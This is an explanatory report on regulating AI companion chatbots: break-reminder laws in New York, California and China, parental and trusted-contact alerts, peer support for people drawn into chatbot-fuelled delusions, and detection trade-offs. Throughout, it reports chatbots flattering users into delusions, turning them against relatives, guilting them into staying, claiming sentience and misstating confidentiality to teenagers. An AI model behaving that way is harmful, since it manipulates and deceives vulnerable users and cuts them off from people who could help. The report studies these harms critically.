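*Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the governor's announcement as carried by Flack Broadcasting, says the notices are meant to "interrupt extended use". But the notice doesn't have to mention a break, and it gives a user who already knows he is talking to software no new reason to stop. California's reminder does suggest a break, but only minors get it, so neither law requires anyone to suggest a break to an adult such as Allan Brooks.

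The laws also don't define a continuing interaction. If a user leaves for twenty minutes to eat, a company could plausibly restart the three-hour clock.

Earlier drafts were stricter. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a version of SB 243 that gave the three-hour reminder to every user. It also required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which is how slot machines keep people playing. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025) proposed a notice saying that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted law requires only a statement that it isn't human. Dropping that wording weakened the notice, because someone who believes an AI is conscious can still agree that it isn't human, and many of the 19 users in the chat-log study wondered whether the AI was sentient.

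### Which chatbots the laws cover

New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* also lists exclusions, including one for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A product like Replika seems to fit the definition easily. ChatGPT is a less clear case, since OpenAI could argue that it is mainly a tool.

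California's definition depends more on what a chatbot can do. It covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. California's approach suits the way people use chatbots for company, since most people who did so in Kirk and colleagues' British survey turned to general-purpose systems.

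### Stricter rules for minors from 2027

On September 10, 2026, California replaced its rules for minors with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the law say his death followed "coaching by ChatGPT." The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI also supported it.

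*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets default limits for users under 18 from July 1, 2027. A session can last at most one hour, and a child can spend at most two hours a day with one company's chatbots. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively or claiming to be sentient. The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

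This is much stronger than a reminder, but the daily limit applies to each company separately. A teenager who has used up two hours with ChatGPT can spend another two with a companion from a different company.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap. It deletes the old three-hour reminder, and nothing in the text delays that deletion past January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. The new limits start six months later, so minors in California could have neither the reminders nor the limits for the first half of 2027 unless companies keep the reminders voluntarily.

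Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on October 28, 2026. The law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, but it sets no time limits. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. The prohibited features include flattery and encouraging users to keep the conversations secret or to isolate themselves. A chatbot also may not use health information or personal matters it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

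The bill's text and Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) give January 1, 2027, as the starting date, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives June 1. Article 47 stays in force, so the three-hour notice continues for everyone. Adults who pass an age check get none of the new protections.

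### Other states, Congress and the courts

Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington requires reminders every three hours in general and every hour for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. China's interval is two hours. Oregon's law is meant to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. Idaho and Nebraska had also enacted chatbot laws by the spring, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

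Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, but a competing Senate measure made its future uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

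States can also use older laws. Levy reports that in October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Such a suit can cover adults and doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a companion. Washington's new law also relies on consumer protection law by treating a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice. A court can then triple the damages, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

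### Breaks that companies chose to add

Some companies limited or interrupted long conversations before any law required it. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation and fifty a day, because very long conversations were making the model's responses less reliable. It soon began to relax the limits. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, but users could dismiss them with a click.

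Character.AI went furthest by ending open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 in November 2025, after first limiting these conversations to two hours a day. A ban like this removes the risk on one platform for minors the company correctly identifies, but they can move to another app. It also takes the companion away from teenagers who used it harmlessly or depended on it for comfort.

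### How a break could help

The simplest benefit of a break is less time with the chatbot. Brooks averaged roughly 14 hours a day, so a two-hour daily limit would have cut his total from about 300 hours to 42. A notice every three hours would have appeared at most about 100 times, and he could have ignored all of them.

Most conversations end long before the three-hour mark, so a reminder at that interval affects only extremely long sessions. These may well include the most dangerous ones, but the user has had three hours of agreement before the reminder appears. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, eight turns with a sycophantic chatbot were enough to make people surer that they were in the right. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would never see California's original reminder.

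A pause might also let doubts return, but whether that helps depends largely on what the user does with them. Brooks took most of his doubts back to ChatGPT. A reminder suggesting that he show the theory to someone who hadn't read the conversation would probably have helped him more than one suggesting only a rest.

The third possible benefit is a new conversation, without the earlier messages that pull a chatbot towards its own past mistakes. An ordinary break doesn't provide this. In Mehta and colleagues' model of the chat logs, a message's influence fades with each turn, not with each hour. A user who returns to the same conversation after eight hours of sleep may have changed, but the chatbot will read the same messages as before.

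| Measure | Less time | A pause | A new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's three-hour notice | Only if the user chooses to stop | Only if the user chooses to stop | No |
| California's original reminder for minors | Only if the user chooses to stop | Only if the user chooses to stop | No |
| Adam's Law | Yes, for each company | Yes | Partly |
| New York's 2026 law for minors | No | No | For personal matters |
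| Microsoft's 2023 limits | For heavy users | Only at the daily limit | Yes |

Adam's Law is rated only "partly" because of an exception for users aged 16 and 17. A stored conversation that they choose to continue doesn't count as memory, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. A 17-year-old who reaches the one-hour limit can therefore return to the same conversation later with its context intact. The law does require a company to guard against its safety measures degrading before it turns memory on by default for this age group, and suggests limits on long conversations as one way to do so.

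New York's twelve-hour rule is stricter, but it covers only health and matters "personal to the user". A theory about numbers might not qualify, so a chatbot's memory could exclude a teenager's breakup but still include its earlier statement that he was a genius at mathematics.

Starting a new conversation can also have a drawback, because it removes the warning signs that helped the better models in Nicholls and colleagues' tests. It is most useful when the chatbot is contributing to the problem.

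### Whether people act on reminders

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on warning labels is the closest test so far of a notice that the user isn't talking to a human. Its plain AI label had no detectable effect even though it stayed on screen throughout, so a notice that appears briefly every three hours seems unlikely to do better. But the conversations were short and the label didn't suggest a break, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a reminder can get someone to end a long session.

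Gambling offers a closer comparison for that. Michael Auer and colleagues compared 800,000 sessions on an online slot machine from before and after the operator added a pop-up message at the thousandth consecutive game. With the message, about nine times as many sessions ended at that point, but these were only about 1% of the sessions that reached it.

Results from social media are similar. TikTok introduced a default limit of one hour a day for teenagers, who could enter a passcode and keep watching. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day in the company's own test.

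These results may not transfer exactly to chatbots. Gamblers lose money as they play, so a pop-up can show them a concrete loss, while a user in a delusional spiral thinks he is making progress. A chatbot can also reply when he mentions the reminder, and some companions already use guilt to delay users who say goodbye, so it makes sense for Adam's Law to cover what the chatbot says about breaks as well as the reminder itself. On the other hand, chatting has more natural stopping points than a continuous stream of videos, because the user has to pause to write each message.

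Breaks that people can't easily dismiss have better evidence behind them than reminders do. Zhao and colleagues' two-week block on AI assistants slightly increased in-person contact. But participants were paid to accept the block, and the trial didn't measure whether their beliefs became more accurate. It also didn't show that a one-hour limit would stop a spiral.

### Making people think before they see the answer

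A system can also add friction when a user makes a decision, rather than at set times. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard, 199 people chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People in these groups were less likely to accept wrong advice than people who were simply shown the advice with an explanation, but they still sometimes accepted it.

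People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. A company that judges its features by user approval would therefore tend to remove the most effective ones. This is an argument for requiring some friction by law, because a company that adds it alone may lose users to competitors that don't.

A chatbot could use the same idea when someone asks whether his discovery is real. Before answering, it could ask how confident he is and what result would prove him wrong. It could also interrupt when he is about to act. A warning when Brooks was about to write to the National Security Agency would have been much better timed than one at the end of an arbitrary three-hour period. This approach hasn't been tested the way Buçinca's designs were, and someone with a fixed belief might answer the questions confidently and carry on. But it would at least reach him before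 his mistake harmed other people.

### Telling an isolated person that the chatbot isn't human

A notice that a companion is not human could hurt the people it is meant to protect. It regularly reminds someone whose only confidant is an AI companion that no person is there. New York's notice is also timed without regard to the conversation, so it could appear just after a user has described wanting to die. The law requires a crisis referral in that situation, but a user who receives both messages might still feel dismissed.

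The notice may also fail to change what people believe. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew attached to friendly chatbots although most didn't think that AI was conscious. A reminder of something they already know seems less likely to distress them, but it still could, because people can know something without dwelling on it. A widow who replays her husband's voicemail greeting knows that it is a recording, but she would not want a message every three hours telling her so.

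Supporters of disclosure can reply that some users really are unsure whether they're talking to a human, and that a company shouldn't profit from their confusion. The case for honesty doesn't depend on whether the notice reduces loneliness or corrects a delusion. They can also point out that a user upset to learn his companion isn't human was relying on a mistaken belief that would probably have hurt him more later.

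That reply is convincing for people who have been misled, and California requires the notice for adults only in that situation. It is a weaker defence of New York's rule, which requires repeating the notice to everyone. But New York's rule is easier to enforce, because nobody has to decide what a reasonable person would believe.

For users who suspect that the chatbot is conscious, its own words probably matter more than either notice. A notice every three hours would appear among frequent claims of sentience, like those in the 19 users' logs, and wouldn't contradict them. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures against such claims, but only in conversations with children.

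## Bringing other people in: trusted contacts, crisis referral and peer support

A break helps most if the user spends it with someone who can question the belief. Allan Brooks's brother tried to do this without success, but Brooks's story later reached another ChatGPT user. James, who goes by his middle name to protect his job, had come to believe that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI, and kept the plan secret so that the company couldn't shut the chatbot down. Then he read about Brooks in The New York Times and within a few paragraphs recognised what had happened to him, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

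### How people got out

Nobody had argued James out of his belief. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply it had drawn him in, and when he sent them the article they replied with sympathy. The article may have worked because it let him judge somebody else's conversation before judging his own. Brooks's second attempt with Gemini was similar in that he asked about a framework that "someone" had created.

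Yang and colleagues at Stanford interviewed nine people who had been through a delusional spiral. Some had contacted outsiders or pursued patents, which could have put their ideas in front of people able to judge them. A poster on the same interviews, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), lists rejecting concerns from family and others among the common experiences. One participant tried to get the chatbot behind the spiral to help analyse it. Another began to do things "that have nothing to do with technology". A third refused to give up chatbots because they were too useful for work, so advice to quit altogether won't suit everyone.

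The published findings cover the first nine of the fifteen people the team had interviewed by April 2026. All nine came from an online community for people with this experience, so they had already recognised that something had gone wrong. Interviews with people still in a spiral might give a very different picture of what helps.

### Why arguing often fails

If a relative flatly contradicts the chatbot, the user has to choose between them. The chatbot may already have given the user reasons to discount the relative, as ChatGPT did with Brooks's brother. Aquilina and colleagues list press reports of a chatbot that encouraged a user with bipolar disorder to cut off people who were helping, and of another that described a man's parents as dangerous. If those parents then argue with their son, they can seem to confirm the warning.

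Giving up the belief is also painful. Brooks told NPR that he felt shame and had suicidal thoughts after ChatGPT replied that none of it was real. A relative who talks someone out of the belief may therefore have to look after a person in more danger than before.

Therapists who treat delusions usually ask how the person arrived at the belief, what else could explain the evidence and how the two of them might find out. They avoid arguing head-on, but they don't agree that the belief is true. A brother could do something similar by asking to read the conversation or suggesting a test whose result a stranger could judge. He could also start by helping with food and sleep, which doesn't require anyone to concede a point. The approach is reasonable, but the interviews and NPR's report don't test it. Dex, whose marriage ended after his wife began communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, had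 hoped that other people's experiences would show him how to reach her, but he has given up that hope.

In a larger set of accounts, users and the people around them describe these episodes differently. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The two groups mostly described different cases, so the table doesn't compare two views of the same person.

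| Feature of the report | From users | From others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Recovery | 8.4% | 0% |

People who have lost insight no longer recognise that something is wrong, so loss of insight is hard to self-report. Morrin and colleagues point out that relatives may also write in about more severe cases, though the similar hospital figures are weak evidence against that explanation. The form for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, which probably raised the figure for isolation.

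In 55 cases the person saw a health professional, and in 39 they went into hospital, 16 of them involuntarily. The survey can't show which treatments worked. Only eight reports described a recovery, but this isn't a recovery rate, because the relatives' form had no question about recovery and people filled in the survey to report harm.

### The Human Line Project

The reports came from a form run by the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, helped found the group after a relative who thought ChatGPT was sentient was involuntarily hospitalized for three weeks. Brisson could find little help, so he wrote to about 25 people who had posted similar stories on Reddit. Around ten replied, and six of their stories involved a death or a hospital stay. The project has since documented almost 300 cases, according to a count cited by Chandra and colleagues.

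The support group now has around 200 members, who talk on Discord and in weekly audio calls. Some have had a spiral, and others are friends or relatives of someone who has. Early on, members spent much of their time reading transcripts and learning how language models work. Now they mostly support one another. The moderators tell members that the group doesn't replace therapy.

James values the group because people disagree with him and take time to reply. The mixed membership makes some of that disagreement painful. Dex says the hardest moments come when someone just out of a spiral still speaks reverently about their chatbot in front of people who feel they have lost a wife or a mother to one. But James thinks those meetings show former users where they were heading. The relatives also learn what the chatbot gave the person, including a feeling of being important and heard, which Dex found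 hard to face. The group gives Marie, whose mother has a close relationship with a chatbot, somewhere to talk without wearing out her husband and friends.

Nobody has measured whether members recover faster than people outside the group, and members who dislike it presumably leave. The group has also supplied much of the evidence about spirals. The chat-log study recruited some of its 19 users from the group, so any agreement between its findings and those of Morrin and colleagues' survey is weaker evidence than agreement between separately recruited samples would be.

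### What chatbots offer now

The simplest way for a chatbot to connect a user with another person is to give a crisis-line number. ChatGPT shows local helplines and may suggest emergency services, a professional or someone the user trusts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude's app would show a banner with helplines when a classifier detected a possible risk of suicide. California's law requires companion chatbots to make such referrals. But chatbots in the 19 users' logs often handled crises badly.

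A referral helps only if the person follows it. The best evidence comes from a 2019 trial by Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues on Koko, a peer-support app. Among users whose posts suggested a crisis, only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services offered. The others often said they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. A short exercise about such obstacles increased reported use of crisis services by 23%, but only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. The trial predates today's chatbots, so it is only a rough guide to how their users behave.

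Some chatbot users have the same reluctance. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, one person complained that systems such as ChatGPT gave "odd suggestions like joining a support group or seeking therapy". Someone who wants to talk can easily take a referral as a refusal to talk. A person who feels like a burden, as in the paper's title, may also not want to wake a friend.

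#### Alerts to parents

OpenAI can also contact somebody directly. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can get an alert about signs of acute distress. In July 2026, the company extended the alerts to cover teenagers who break its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). Since 2025, Character.AI has offered a milder version, a weekly email to parents that lists which characters their teenager spent time with and for how long, without the contents of the chats.

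When the non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, the prompts triggered only two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 warranted a crisis resource. In separate tests with more than a dozen newly linked accounts, conversations of up to an hour triggered no alerts.

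OpenAI replied that much of the testing came before the full launch of its family controls and that linking accounts can take several hours. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert.

Two out of 251 shouldn't be read as a detection rate, however, because a message can deserve a helpline number without justifying a call to a parent, and one alert might reasonably cover several messages. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* also explains that some test accounts were set up as 17-year-olds with no linked parent, so there may have been no parent to alert in part of the testing. The hour-long conversations are stronger evidence of missed cases.

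OpenAI aims to send an alert within an hour once the accounts are linked, but alerts took 24 hours or more in a Common Sense Media test in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Golin, a critic quoted in the article, wants OpenAI to publish how many chats it flags, how many people review them and how long each review takes. OpenAI also gave no baseline for judging the number of reports it made to the police in the third quarter of 2026, which was more than 200, according to Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

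#### A contact the user chooses

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one person for ChatGPT to notify. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* sets out the steps:

1. The user invites another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact.
3. Trained staff review the conversation, aiming to finish within an hour.
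4. If they agree that there may be a serious danger, the contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up and suggesting that they check in.

The message contains no transcript or details. In the May announcement, OpenAI described the trigger as self-harm, while the help page refers to suicide. Under either wording, delusions alone don't trigger the message, so Brooks could have spent three weeks on his theory without OpenAI alerting anyone.

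Extending the feature to delusions would be difficult, because a contact who hears that a friend has strange beliefs may start by telling him they are false. The contact's task is clearer when the concern is suicide. OpenAI asks contacts to reach out and show care, and says it doesn't expect them to act as counsellors. Its *Adding and managing a trusted contact* also encourages users to discuss beforehand what support would look like.

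ChatGPT's trusted contact feature is in a settings menu, and few people plan for a crisis while they feel well. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) includes an estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, and notes that someone already in crisis may find the feature hard to set up. ChatGPT could offer it after an ordinary conversation about a bad week, when choosing a contact would be easier.

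### China's rules

China has made emergency contacts compulsory for some services. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not question-answering services, work assistants or teaching tools that don't offer it. A general-purpose assistant that people use for comfort could be covered or excluded.

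Under the final text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must require users to give information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is in danger or they face a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly reach the contact.

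| Feature | Who chooses the contact | What leads to a message |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental alerts | A parent and teenager link accounts | Signs of acute distress, or breaking the rules on violence |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | The adult user, if they want one | Talk of suicide that suggests serious danger |
| China's rules | The user, who must name a guardian or emergency contact | Danger to life or health, or a major financial loss |

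The financial trigger is unusual and could catch some delusions that the American features miss, for example when a user is about to put his savings into an imaginary invention. But like ChatGPT's features, the Chinese rules have no trigger for a false belief that hasn't yet led to danger.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2025 draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, required a member of staff to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, but required emergency contacts at registration only from minors and elderly people. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) relay the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Staffing would also have been hard, since a company would need more than 8,000 full-time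 staff to take over a million conversations a week for 20 minutes each.

The final rules drop the takeover and extend the contact requirement to users of all ages. They also weaken the break reminder. The draft required companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, but the final version only requires a reminder every two hours to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this reminder as applying to users who show signs of dependence. It seems more likely to apply to any continuous use, since the translated text covers that in a separate sentence.

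Fines can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. That is a small sum for a large company, but regulators can also order a service to close. The rules are too new for there to be evidence on how many messages companies have sent or whether the messages helped.

### How many alerts would be right

Any system that watches for a rare problem produces many false alarms. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is OpenAI's own estimate. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These accuracy figures are invented, and for a million users they give:

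| | Signs of psychosis or mania | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 alerts are correct, or about 6%. Catching every true case would barely raise that share, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of healthy users. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,600 healthy users.

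Having a person review each alert greatly improves accuracy. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, 567 true alerts and about 500 false ones remain, so just over half are right. But the detector and reviewers together now miss 133 of the 700 people, and the improvement depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the detector. At 900 million weekly users, the detector would also produce about 9.6 million alerts a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take nearly 20,000 full-time staff.

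The right threshold depends on what follows an alert. Showing a helpline number to someone who is fine does little harm, so a company can accept many false alarms when that is the only response. It needs much better evidence before it alerts a user's mother, and better evidence still before it calls the police.

The same detector's alerts are also correct much more often in a group where the problem is common. If 5% of the people who had switched it on were ill in a given week, about 83% of its alerts would be correct. This is a good reason to focus on people who ask for monitoring because they know they are at risk.

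### Instructions written in advance

People who have had psychosis often know how their episodes begin. In a 2025 preprint, *Delusions by Design?*, Hamilton Morrin and other psychiatrists proposed that people use this knowledge to write "digital advance statements" while they are well. A user might write that if he mentions sleeping three hours a night and having a special mission, the chatbot should stop developing the idea, ask about his medication and suggest that he ring his sister. He could also list people it must never contact.

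Psychiatry has used similar documents for years to record which treatments a patient wants in a crisis. In a 2016 meta-analysis of four trials, Mark de Jong and colleagues found that these documents reduced compulsory admissions by about 23%. Clinicians read the documents in those trials, though, and a chatbot may not follow one as reliably.

A user can already put something like this in ChatGPT's custom instructions, but he can delete it as soon as he decides that he isn't ill. A company could delay the deletion by several days. The instruction might also lose its influence in a long conversation, as other safety behaviour did in DelusionEval, so a separate program should probably check for the warning signs. The user also has to give a company a description of his illness, and he could trigger the response he wrote for periods of illness when he is well and merely enthusiastic.

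The larger limitation is that most people in Morrin and colleagues' survey would have had no reason to write one. Of the 95 who reported their own case, only eight had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. The raters thought that 45% of all 185 reports described a first episode of a new mental illness.

### Privacy, unsafe families and people with no one

People tell chatbots some things because they expect no one else to find out. If they learn that staff may read a conversation and alert a relative, some will stop mentioning suicide, and then the chatbot can't respond to it. OpenAI limits the intrusion by warning adult users before it alerts anyone and by leaving the details out of the alert. But Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says ChatGPT assured testers posing as teenagers that it wouldn't tell anyone about their conversations. That could be untrue for a teenager with a linked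 parent account, and one who found out might never trust the chatbot enough to mention suicide again.

An alert may go to the very person who is endangering the user. A teenager could be talking about self-harm because of a violent father whose account is the linked one. Letting users choose their own contact avoids much of this risk, and parental alerts would be safer if a teenager could name an aunt or a school counsellor instead. It is still hard to tell a real threat at home from one that a chatbot has encouraged the user to imagine, and a reviewer who reads only the conversation has no outside evidence to check it against. When a user says he is afraid of his family, it is therefore safer to contact a crisis service first.

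Alerts will miss other users. They can't cover a second account or a different company's chatbot, and someone like James, who thought he was hiding a rescue from OpenAI, is unlikely to have let OpenAI contact his friends. Relatives may notice the change before any software does, but only if they see him.

The people who most need this help are often the least able to use it, because they have nobody to name and Trusted Contact requires a particular adult to accept the role. An invitation that lapses after a week could also hurt someone who had only one person to ask. A clinic or support group could offer trained volunteers to fill this role. A volunteer who had never met Brooks could have asked how he was but, unlike his brother, would not have known how he normally ate and slept.
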